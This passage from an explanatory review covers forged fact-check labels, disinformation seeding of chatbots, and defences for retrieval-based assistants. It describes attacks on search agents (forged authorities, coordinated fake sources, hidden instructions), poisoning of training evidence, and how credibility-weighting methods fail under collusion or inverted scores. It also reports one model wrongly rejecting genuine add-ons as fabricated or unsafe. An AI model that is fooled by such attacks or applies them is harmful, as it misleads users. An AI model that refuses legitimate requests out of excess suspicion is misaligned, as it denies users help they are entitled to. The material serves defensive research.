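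Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that repeated a claim only to call it disinformation. But their own sample of 416 answers covers only 13 questions, so replacing a few questions could have changed the 5% considerably.

Alyukov and colleagues also doubt that the cause is "grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will absorb them. They propose data voids instead, which are subjects on which reputable sources have published little. If grooming worked, they argue, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Of the 34 citations of Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 from narrow questions that the researchers had written to match Pravda stories. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

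This is good evidence that Pravda content has not influenced chatbots on every subject. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because an operator who wants his pages retrieved would do best on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Whether anyone acted deliberately matters for judging Russia's intentions, but in either case the assistant has only bad sources on the question.

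More recent results are better than those of 2025, though still far from 5%. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of them. They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if the beginning, the analysis and the conclusion were all correct, so Meta AI's answer about Le Point failed even though Meta AI warned in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

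The language of the question also matters. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference to the sources and systems chatbots rely on in each language.

Audits can produce very different results because they define failure differently. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves a false claim uncorrected but doesn't spread it.

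All these audits tested chatbots on false claims rather than false verdicts, so they don't measure how often a chatbot cites GFCN or War on Fakes as a fact-checker. The problem is plausible for obscure claims about the war in Ukraine, where data voids may leave an imitation issuer's "fact-check" as the only one published.

Blocking known domains gives limited protection. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

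### Experiments with forged authority and false agreement

The most detailed experiment on fake sources is SearchGEO, from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, legal help and consumer software, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. The models could search the web through software that returned stored Google results. In the attacks, the software replaced the first result, or the first three, with pages promoting an invented product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's answer recommended that product or service. Each model was given a clean version of every question and six attacked versions, one for each kind of attack, which makes 308 cases per model.

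| What the attacker planted | Average success across 13 models | Highest success on any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden statements that looked like evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet making a claim that the page didn't contain | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source with forged authority, such as a fake journal | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that agreed without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
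| A forged authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Models mostly ignored hidden commands but were more easily misled by fabricated evidence, which contained no command for them to refuse. A forged label is also evidence rather than an instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages probably won't protect it against forged labels.

The choice of model had the largest effect on overall success, which ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two most resistant models seemed to resist in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched less, and Chen and colleagues think it relied more on information from its training.

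These figures leave out partial effects. In 15% of the cases where the authority-and-citations attack failed, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave eight such answers across the 264 attacks.

With Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted sources. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Printing the same forged authority two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did the sources' position in the results.

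This seems to conflict with the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which printing a table twice under one user's name was enough to overturn a model's preference. Their models were mostly older and smaller, and had to choose between two tables with no other information, whereas Gemini 3 Flash had up to ten results and could search again. Ignoring exact copies is right, but an attacker can have software write three different articles almost as easily as one. Those three are worth no more as evidence than one, because the attacker controls them all.

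Chen and colleagues tested two possible defences on three models. One was a prompt that ranked types of evidence, required two or three independent sources for a claim, and told the model to treat web content as potentially hostile. The other was a slightly modified version of the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents.

| Attack success | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw setup |
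|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt stopped hidden text completely on all three models. But on Gemini 3 Flash, a single forged authority still succeeded 25.0% of the time, down from 27.3%, and the success rate of the authority-and-citations attack rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%, likely because that attack appears to supply the two or three sources the prompt requires. OpenClaw's setup more than doubled the success rate of a single forged authority on the same model, from 27.3% to 59.1%, though Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

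A model can also avoid being fooled by rejecting too much. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models which add-on to install for each of ten OpenClaw tasks. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons, which are real, as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well. When three planted sources recommended an invented add-on, Claude always refused, while GPT-5.4 mini always accepted it and gave the command to install it.

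GPT-5.4 mini resisted nearly all the attacks in the main experiment, so its failure here suggests that its resistance depended on knowing the established products. It probably knew much less about add-ons for a new framework. Claude's excessive caution did not extend to three clean questions about another agent framework or eight about ordinary developer tools, where it wrongly rejected nothing. A model that made the same error with labels would dismiss genuine verdicts from fact-checkers it doesn't know.

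SearchGEO tested product recommendations, so applying its results to fact-check labels is an inference. The results may understate the danger, since the products were invented and a model could distrust them because it had never heard of them, whereas a forged label can concern a real event. The results may also overstate the danger, because a reader can check a fact-checker's verdict at its source, and an invented supplement has no such source. Chen and colleagues barred their fake sources from impersonating real institutions, so the experiment covers invented issuers but not labels forged under AFP's name.

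The success rates also apply only if the attacker has already got his pages into the top results. The flagship models of late 2026 may do better than these 13 models, which are older.

### When the training evidence is false

False evidence can also harm a fact-checking model during training. Qazi and colleagues measured the damage by adding false evidence to the collections used to train DeBERTa-v3-base, a small classifier that reads a claim with retrieved sentences and predicts a rating. For each training claim, another model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote five fluent sentences that pointed to the wrong rating. For a true claim that Amazon had asked the public to donate towards sick pay, for example, one sentence cited company statements denying it.

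The false sentences made up only 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, but they were about the right subjects, so the search step retrieved them often. They accounted for as much as 35.2% of the evidence retrieved for the training claims. On LIAR-RAW, a dataset with six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire", the verifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell by about half, from 0.27 to 0.14, averaged over five runs. On RAWFC, which has three ratings, it fell by about 7%.

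The evidence at test time was clean, so the verifier did worse because of what it had learned in training. Its training examples had kept their correct ratings, but much of the evidence contradicted those ratings. It probably learned that evidence is a poor guide to the rating, or even that some kinds of refutation go with true claims. A model trained on pages with inverted labels could learn the same thing about labels.

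Qazi and colleagues' defence is a filter called GLAD, which takes 20 retrieved sentences and keeps the 10 that look least suspicious. A sentence looks suspicious if its meaning is far from the other retrieved sentences, or if its vocabulary sets it apart from the largest group. GLAD removed 70–86% of the false sentences. It recovered 73–80% of the lost performance on LIAR-RAW, and brought the scores on RAWFC close to those of a clean collection. GLAD made no clear difference to accuracy when there was no attack.

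Discarding ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove about half of the false ones, which makes the detection rate less impressive. Still, two earlier filters removed fewer false sentences than GLAD, at 54–72% and 27–38%. Qazi and colleagues point out that their attacker didn't know about the filter and that all the false sentences came from one model. An attacker who knew about GLAD could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

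GLAD treats agreement among the retrieved sentences as a sign of honesty, but sentences that repeat the same false claim also agree. If nine pages repeat a rumour and one carries a fact-check rejecting it, such a filter might remove the fact-check. Developers should exempt confirmed verdicts before filtering the rest.

### Checking a label at its source

A safer approach starts by treating a label in page text as something that the page claims. If the voter-fraud blogger writes "AFP: True", the assistant has learned that the blogger says AFP rated the story true. The same applies to ClaimReview markup, because anyone can put a fact-checker's name in its reviewer field. Software can then check the label as follows:

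1. Identify the issuer, and take its web address from a list that the developer trusts. The link on the page may lead to an imitation.
2. Look for the verdict on the issuer's own site, or in public fact-check data such as Google's search service, keeping only results from the issuer's domain.
3. Compare the claim that the issuer checked with the one on the page, including names, numbers and places. GFCN's article about The Sun would fail here, because the newspaper hadn't made the claim.
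4. Check the date, and whether the issuer has since changed its verdict.
5. Pass the result to the model in a field that page authors can't write to.

The result should record what the software found, because "verified" and "not verified" are too coarse.

| What the software finds | What it passes to the model |
|---|---|
| The issuer's site has the same verdict on the same claim | The verdict as confirmed, with the claim, date and address |
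| The issuer's site has a different verdict | The issuer's actual verdict, and a warning that the page misreports it |
| The issuer is known, but the software can't find the verdict | "Unconfirmed", with a list of the places it searched |
| No trusted list includes the issuer | "Unknown issuer", with the label treated as the page's own claim |

Failing to find a label is stronger evidence of forgery when the search is more thorough. In the earlier example, a forger controls a tenth of all labels and the model starts at 50%, so a "false" label is genuine about 89% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' test, Google's tool returned nothing for 84.2% of claims that fact-checkers had debunked. If it missed genuine labels at that rate, an empty result would lower the 89% only to about 87%. If a search of the issuer's own site found 95% of its verdicts, an empty result would lower the 89% to about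 29%.

Checking labels helps even if the check is imperfect. In that example, forgery reduced a label's likelihood ratio from 45 to 6.9. Suppose the software wrongly confirms one forged label in ten and confirms every genuine one. A confirmed label then has a ratio of about 29. If the software also fails to confirm half of the genuine labels, the ratio is still about 21. Developers can therefore use a strict check, as long as the model treats "unconfirmed" as missing information and not as proof of forgery. To run fewer checks, they can check a label only when it would change the answer.

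Detecting false agreement requires checking the whole group of sources. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing where content came from, testing whether sources are independent and following chains of citations. Baker and Bengani show what a test of independence might look for. Almost all of the 42 websites in the leaked files shared one Russian internet address. Three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia also shared an address, and all three were registered in January. Honest sites often share hosting too, so a shared address is a reason to look further but doesn't prove a common owner.

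Models can sometimes trace sources without special software. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

### What registers and signatures can prove

A register of fact-checkers helps identify a label's issuer. The best known is the IFCN's, which had 179 active members in May 2025, according to J-Wire's *The ‘fact check’ network waging a war on truth* (2025). Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* explains that members must follow a code on transparency, fairness, non-partisanship and rigorous methods, and undergo further checks before certification. A listing is therefore evidence that someone has examined how the organisation works.

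Rosauro notes that neither the IFCN nor the European network publishes its members' verdicts centrally. Their registers can therefore show that a fact-checker is a member, but not that it gave a particular verdict. GFCN, by contrast, collects its fact-checks on one site, which makes them easier for software to find.

An issuer's absence from a register means little. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, and the IFCN has 179 members, so more than half of the projects are outside it. Some of those belong to other networks, some are new and some have probably never applied. A model should treat an unlisted issuer as unknown and look at its evidence.

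Software can't rely on checking whether an issuer belongs to a network with a published code, because GFCN's members would pass that test. An assistant's developer usually has to decide which registers to trust. People who distrust the IFCN will object to its use, and the developer can answer them only by publishing the list of trusted registers and the reasons for it. Using ratings of issuers still requires someone to decide which raters to trust.

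A digital signature could replace some of this searching. The issuer would sign each label with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the key's holder signed the label and that nobody had altered it. The signature should cover the exact claim, the verdict, the date and the address of the content. If it covered only the word "false", an attacker could copy the signed label onto another page. The assistant would also need a way to check whether the issuer had withdrawn the verdict.

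Signatures leave several attacks open. An attacker can still delete a signed label, and the assistant won't know the label existed unless it searches for one. A signature also identifies only a key, so a register has to connect the key to an organisation. Even then, a valid signature doesn't show that a verdict is reliable, since GFCN could validly sign all of its verdicts.

A genuine label can still be wrong. Confirming that AFP published a verdict rules out forgery but not errors by AFP, so the likelihood ratio in the invented example can return to 45 but no higher.

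## Training a model to give labels the right weight

Even a genuine label is useful only if the model gives it the right weight, and models not trained for this often give labels too little or too much. Prompting has only partly corrected the problem. Developers can also fine-tune the model, change how it processes low-rated documents, or have software weigh the sources before the model answers. Most published methods are designed to make models rely more on credibility scores, but trust-swap augmentation, which Su and colleagues developed alongside the TRUSTSWAP test, is designed to stop ratings from changing the verdict.

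### Fine-tuning on documents with credibility levels

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models for what they call credibility-aware generation. Starting from existing question-answering datasets, they used a retriever, software that scores how well a text matches a question, to label each question's documents as high, medium or low credibility. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labeled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B to write such explanations.

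One test of this training used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with real articles and fake ones written by language models. Every fake article had a low credibility label. When three quarters of the articles were fake, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B answered 61.3% of the questions correctly. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which saw the same labels but didn't have the training, answered 31.5% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The training didn't always make up for a weaker model. When half the articles were fake, ChatGPT scored 60.4% with the labels in its prompt, compared with 47.3% and 52.9% for the two fine-tuned LLaMA models.

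The marks in the training data measured relevance, not reliability, so a "low" document was usually one that didn't contain the answer. The models still applied their training to fake news, so they had learned something fairly general about the word "low". But the training can't have taught them how often a fact-checker is wrong, because the only errors in the data were the retriever's.

Those errors lowered scores substantially. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with many distracting passages, the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B scored 34.0% with the retriever's marks and 62.6% with marks that correctly identified the supporting passages. Across three datasets, correct marks added 14.4 percentage points on average. Marks that an attacker had inverted would presumably lower scores more than a retriever's ordinary mistakes.

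### Scaling attention by a credibility score

A developer can also apply a credibility score inside the model, without fine-tuning it. As a model processes each token, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, which determines how much the model draws on it. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the weights on a document's tokens by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the document's score, then rescales the weights in each head so that they still add up to 1.

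CrAM adjusts only some of a model's attention heads. It chooses them using 100 questions, each paired with one false document that supports a wrong answer. It blocks that document in one head at a time, measures how much the probability of the wrong answer falls, and selects the heads with the largest falls. Adjusting every head worked less well in all three models tested.

The multiplier for a document is

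(its score − the lowest score) / (the highest score − the lowest score)

If three documents score 9, 8.5 and 8 out of 10, CrAM gives them multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the chosen heads ignore the third document completely despite its high score. Scores of 9, 5 and 1 would give the same multipliers. CrAM therefore uses only the documents' credibility relative to each other, while calibrated deference would also require using how credible each one is on its own.

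In the main experiment, each model received four genuine documents and one false one. The table shows the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that exactly matched the correct answer. "Perfect scores" means every genuine document scored 10 and the false one scored 1. In the other columns, GPT-3.5 assigned the scores.

| Use of the scores | TriviaQA, perfect scores | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 scores | Natural Questions, perfect scores | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scores |
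|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 36.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Shown in the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 | 29.9 | 24.2 |
| Low-scored documents removed | not tested | 57.7 | not tested | 26.6 |
| CrAM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

The model scored 64.3% on TriviaQA and 33.1% on Natural Questions when given only the four genuine documents. CrAM with perfect scores did slightly better, even with a false document included. Deng and colleagues suspect that some false documents revealed the correct answer by denying it, for example by stating that Einstein, not Roentgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

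With imperfect scores, CrAM outperformed simply removing low-scored documents by 1.4 to 4.5 points across the three models, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a filter. Deng and colleagues assume that good scores are available. If an attacker reversed the scores, CrAM would block the true document in the heads that matter most and leave the false one at full strength. A model can disregard a wrong score that it reads in its prompt, but it can't disregard one applied through CrAM.

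### Estimating reliability from agreement

Two other methods need no outside ratings, because software estimates reliability from how well sources agree. The first, RA-RAG, comes from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. It rates the sources in advance:

1. A model answers a set of test questions from each source's documents separately. A filter replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
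2. The sources vote on the answer to each question, at first with equal weights.
3. The software estimates each source's reliability as the share of its answers that matched the winner, leaving out "I don't know".
4. With N sources, a source with reliability w gets a new weight of N × w − 1. The software repeats the vote until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the software starts with the most reliable source, works down the list until it has answers from four, and takes a weighted vote. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and 0.1 gives −0.1, so one reliable source can outvote any number of unreliable ones once the software has distinguished them.

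Hwang and colleagues tested this on nine simulated sources, some correct 90% of the time and the others 10%. When seven of the nine were unreliable, Llama3-8B answered 55.8% of Natural Questions correctly using estimates of each source's reliability, compared with 32.7% when every source's vote counted equally. Using the true reliabilities also gave 55.8%.

The method could succeed with only two good sources because the bad sources picked their wrong answers independently, each at random from nine possibilities. When two bad sources both covered a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 9% of the time, whereas two good sources both gave the right answer 81% of the time.

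Collusion removes this advantage. Suppose five of nine sources always give the same false answer and the other four are always right. The false answer wins the first vote by five to four. The colluding sources then get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 8 each, while the honest ones get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds don't change these values. A more careful attacker could answer the test questions honestly and lie about a single subject, as imitation fact-checkers do. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a reliable account can suddenly start publishing falsehoods if someone hacks it.

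They also tried the method on real claims by two unnamed politicians, using GPT-4o-mini and Google News. The method estimated the politicians' reliabilities at 17.5% and 53.9%, close to the 16.5% and 60.6% calculated from PolitiFact's verdicts. This is encouraging, but Google News could have returned PolitiFact's own articles, in which case the software would have partly copied the verdicts it was supposed to predict.

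The second method, from Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, rates only the documents retrieved for one question. Software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings are close together. CrEst assumes that an ideal "true" document exists and that the real documents differ from it independently. The squared distance between two documents is then, on average, the sum of their squared distances from the ideal one. With three documents, this gives three equations, and the first document's squared distance from the ideal is

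(d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2

where d₁₂ is the squared distance between documents 1 and 2. If d₁₂ is 2 and the other two are 6, documents 1 and 2 are each at a squared distance of 1 from the ideal and document 3 is at 5. CrEst defines credibility as the inverse, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0.2. The software puts the scores in the prompt or, as in CrAM, uses them to scale attention.

The prompt version of CrEst raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the PopQA dataset from 60.3% to 63.5%, and Gemma 7B's from 48.8% to 70.3%. But it lowered Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA from 26.6% to 22.6%.

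The method assumes that documents are independent, so copied or coordinated versions of one false story will look credible. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, but it is probably more common in data voids.

Similar embeddings also don't mean that two documents agree. A report that a rally drew three million people and a report that it drew 110,000 share nearly all their words. As Adila and colleagues replaced the correct answer with another word of the same kind in more documents, it became harder to distinguish corrupted documents from genuine ones by the distances between their embeddings.

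### Background on the source when evidence conflicts

A developer can also tell the model about the sources that disagree. Ge, Wu and colleagues built the CONFACT dataset to study this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the questions. One question was whether the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over President Macron's comments about Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, while the BBC reported that he called the story fake.

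For the background, Ge and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings where they existed. For other sources, a language model searched for the publisher's history and wrote a summary. They tried adding this information at three stages:

- During retrieval, software removes documents from low-credibility sources.
- During ranking, software adds a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score, so that good sources move up.
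- When the model writes its answer, it sees a description of the source beside each paragraph.

Ge and colleagues found that models resolved conflicts much better when they used source credibility effectively. The three stages differ in how well the system can recover from a wrong rating. A filter deletes the document, and a low rank can have the same effect if the model reads only the top paragraphs. A written description leaves the text in place and gives the model reasons it can compare with the evidence.

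People also need background on sources. Of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable, human annotators judged 69.8% to be trustworthy. Background can also help when most of the retrieved pages repeat a false claim, because a majority vote among the pages would then favor that claim. But if the raters all relied on the same mistaken report, their descriptions would all pass the same error to the model.

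### How trust-swap augmentation works

The correct answer is "no" for 486 of CONFACT's 611 questions. This imbalance became a problem when Su and colleagues used part of the dataset for training. Of their 311 training claims, 211 came from CONFACT, and all of those were false. The other 100 were scientific claims that were either true or lacked enough evidence, and they had only high-rated sources. As a result, low-rated sources appeared only with false claims.

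A model could therefore get the reward for a correct verdict without reading the evidence, by answering "refutes" whenever it saw a low rating. The 8B model's results suggest that it mostly learned to abstain more often, but nothing in the training data would have taught it that a low-rated source can be right.

Trust-swap augmentation removes this shortcut by training on two copies of each claim that has a source rated "high" or "low". One copy keeps the original ratings, and the other swaps "high" and "low" but keeps the same evidence, source names and correct verdict. For example, a true claim whose sources were all rated high also appears with those sources rated low, and the correct answer is still "supports".

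The reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight answers to the same input. The original and swapped copies form separate groups, so the model has to learn the correct verdict on each. Su and colleagues also tried putting both copies in one group of 16 and adding a reward for matching verdicts, but in their main test, which used AVeriTeC claims with the plain prompt, this didn't reduce flips.

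The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, compared with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Claims | Prompt | Flip rate after ordinary fine-tuning | Change with swapped copies (percentage points) | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Plain | 8.9% | −1.1 | Yes |
| AVeriTeC | With the rule | 20.0% | −1.5 | Yes |
| SciFact | Plain | 3.8% | −0.6 | No |
| SciFact | With the rule | 10.1% | +0.4 | No |
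| CONFACT | Plain | 4.4% | −1.5 | Yes |
| CONFACT | With the rule | 8.2% | −1.7 | Yes |

The four clear reductions were 7–35% of the original flip rates. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points across the six settings, so the method did not reduce flips by making the model worse at fact-checking. Low ratings still lowered the model's confidence and made it ask for more evidence. The method also helped with a change the model had not seen in training. Removing all the ratings changed 6.5% of its confident verdicts, down from 7.9%.

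These are small gains. In the first row of the table, the method prevented about one flip per 90 confident verdicts. It reduced switches to and from "not enough information", but reversals between "supports" and "refutes" stayed at 1.9%. Of the 29 AVeriTeC claims that flipped in at least four of five ordinary training runs, 23 still flipped in all three runs with swapped copies.

For Qwen3-8B, the flip rate was 15.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.7% with swapped copies, a difference that could easily be chance. Reversals rose by 0.4 points. Su and colleagues suggest that the 8B model may have learned too little from the swapped copies, because they had to use a learning rate a quarter as large to keep its training stable. They didn't test this explanation.

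### Labels that are wrong at a realistic rate

When every example is swapped, a claim with only high-rated sources appears once with high ratings and once with low ones, whether it is true or false. Low ratings are therefore equally common on true and false claims, so their likelihood ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, a model that learned this perfectly would give the ratings no weight in its verdict. Su and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

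That is the right result under the strict contract, but the model can't learn calibrated deference from it, because it is never trained on labels that are informative but sometimes wrong. A developer could provide such labels by inverting some at a realistic rate. Suppose a label has only two values, "true" and "false", and training software inverts it on a share e of claims, chosen at random. The label's likelihood ratio is then (1 − e)/e.

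| Share of labels inverted | Likelihood ratio | Belief that a claim labeled "false" is false, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 100% |
| 2% | 49 | 98% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 25% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |

Low ratings in the original training claims correspond to the first row, and low ratings in the swapped copies correspond to the last row. A plain "false" from an established fact-checker probably belongs at around 2–5%, given a ratio in the tens. For a Community Note that disputes the central claim, a ratio between 5 and 30 corresponds to about 3–17%.

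Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training on credibility labels, and a developer would have to settle several details. Real issuers mislabel true and false claims at different rates, so it would be better to generate the training labels separately for each, for example by putting "false" on 90% of the checked claims that are false and 2% of those that are true. Issuers also leave most claims unlabeled, so the data should include many unchecked claims, both true and false, to keep the model from treating a missing label as approval.

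The proportion of false training claims also affects how reliable a "true" label is. If 80% of the claims are false, as in CONFACT, and software inverts 10% of the labels, 31% of the claims labeled "true" will be false. With equal numbers of true and false claims, 10% will be. A model trained mostly on false claims could underrate the credibility of ordinary web pages.

Training with low error rates also takes many examples. At an inversion rate of 2%, a set of 311 claims would contain about six inverted labels. By chance it might contain four or nine, which would make the ratio of correct to inverted labels about 77 to 1 or 34 to 1. Drawing new labels each time the software reuses a claim would average out this variation.

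Inverting labels at random also teaches the model that errors are unrelated to the subject. Real errors are more common on ambiguous claims, and forgers choose subjects that matter to them, so the software should invert more labels in both cases. The evidence should also vary in strength. If the documents always settle the question, the model has no reason to learn from the label, and if they never do, it won't learn when to overrule the label.

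### Why the reward should score a probability

Training on realistic labels won't teach a model how much to trust them if the reward depends only on its verdict. Suppose the label is the only evidence, half the claims are true, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The model gets the most reward by always following the label. That would still be true if 40% of the labels were wrong, so the model would learn complete deference in both cases. The model can learn the difference only if it states a probability and the reward depends on that probability.

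A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. The rule is proper if the model gets the best average score by stating the correct probability. The Brier score is a proper rule with a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that the claim is false, and o is 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true.

If the correct probability that a claim is false is 90%, an answer of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 when the claim is false and 0.81 when it is true, for an average of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. An answer of 100% gets no penalty nine times out of ten and a penalty of 1 the other time, for an average of 0.10. In general, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the correct probability and p is the model's answer. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

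Su and colleagues tested a reward with a calibration term that was linear and therefore not proper. The term was 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The next table compares the two rules as penalties when the correct probability is 90%.

| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average linear penalty |
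|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 90% | **0.09** | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 | **0.10** |

The linear rule rewards the model for claiming certainty. The training reward that included this rule also failed to reduce flips, but it had several other terms, so the result doesn't show that the rule caused the failure.

The Brier score is less useful when labels are very reliable. If the correct probability is 98%, stating 99.9% raises the average penalty by only about 2%, so the model has little incentive to distinguish a strong label from a perfect one. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the same overstatement raises the average penalty by about 42%.

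A developer shouldn't simply add a Brier reward to training on swapped copies. The ratings in those copies carry no information about the truth, so a proper scoring rule would teach the model to stop adjusting its confidence to ratings, which Su and colleagues want it to keep doing. It would be safer to train two outputs on different data. The developer could use swapped copies to train a verdict on what the passages support, and realistically noisy labels with a proper scoring rule to train the probability that the claim is true.

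### Learning which issuers to trust

Training with a single error rate for all labels would teach the model to trust every issuer equally. Suppose a third of the labels come from an issuer that is wrong 2% of the time, a third from one that is wrong 10% of the time, and a third from one that guesses and is wrong half the time. A model that can't distinguish the issuers will train on labels that are wrong 20.7% of the time overall. It will learn a ratio of right to wrong labels of 3.8 for all three issuers, when the true ratios are 49, 9 and 1.

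Adding the issuers' names would let the model learn each ratio, but it could do so by memorising the names, which wouldn't help with an unfamiliar fact-checker. To prevent this, the training software could keep inventing new issuers and supply information, such as a track record, from which the model can estimate their reliability. If 18 of an issuer's last 20 labels proved correct, and all error rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the next label has a 19/22, or 86%, chance of being correct, and the issuer's ratio is about 6. An issuer with two correct labels out of two has a 75% chance and a ratio of 3, so a longer record with some mistakes can deserve more trust than a short perfect one.

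The same approach can prepare a model for forged labels. Labels in a protected metadata field could be wrong 2% of the time, and identical labels in page text 30% of the time, so that the model learns to consider where a label appears. To prepare the model for fake fact-checkers, some invented issuers should be accurate on most subjects but wrong on a subject in which their owner has a stake.

### Keeping false claims out of the model's knowledge

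Training data for this purpose has to contain false claims, and labeling them doesn't make them safe to train on. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on documents marked as false can still implant their claims in the model, probably because fine-tuning on a whole document rewards the model for predicting every part of it. If a page-long story about Cape Breton's new time zone begins with a notice that the story is false, most of the training still goes into making the story's details more probable.

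Developers can reduce the risk by putting the documents in the model's input and training only on its response. Pan and colleagues did this by counting errors only in the explanation the model writes. Trust-swap augmentation also puts the evidence in the input and applies the reward to the model's answer. An explanation that retells a false story at length still trains the model to repeat it, so it is better for a response to start with what is true and mention the false claim briefly.

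Invented people and events are safer training material, because believing a false statement about a person who doesn't exist does little harm. But a model can't learn from them how to weigh a label against what it already knows, so the data also needs some real claims. For real claims, training only on the response is especially important if the software inverts labels. A tenth of the false documents might then be labeled true, and a model trained to predict the whole text would learn the false claims along with the labels endorsing them.

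## Testing whether a model gives labels the right weight

A developer who trains a model on labels with realistic error rates needs to test whether the training worked. Several published tests measure how models treat good and bad sources, but none appears to measure whether a model gives a label the right weight.

### What existing tests measure

The Synthetic Media Literacy Test checks whether models ignore sources they shouldn't trust. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had GPT-4o write about each one in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica and the New York Times to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and fan fiction. Each document came with the web address of its supposed source. Since the subjects didn't exist, a model could find the answers only in the documents.

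The test has three tasks, and the prompt for each tells the model to discard less trustworthy sources:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only one document answers the question, and it is a bad source. The model should write "I don't know".
- **Resolving a conflict.** A good source and a bad one give different numbers, and the model should give the good source's number.
- **Writing selectively.** The model summarises a subject from a good source and a bad one, and should leave out whatever only the bad one mentions.

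The table shows error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, where there was one, was Britannica.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a conflict | Writing selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
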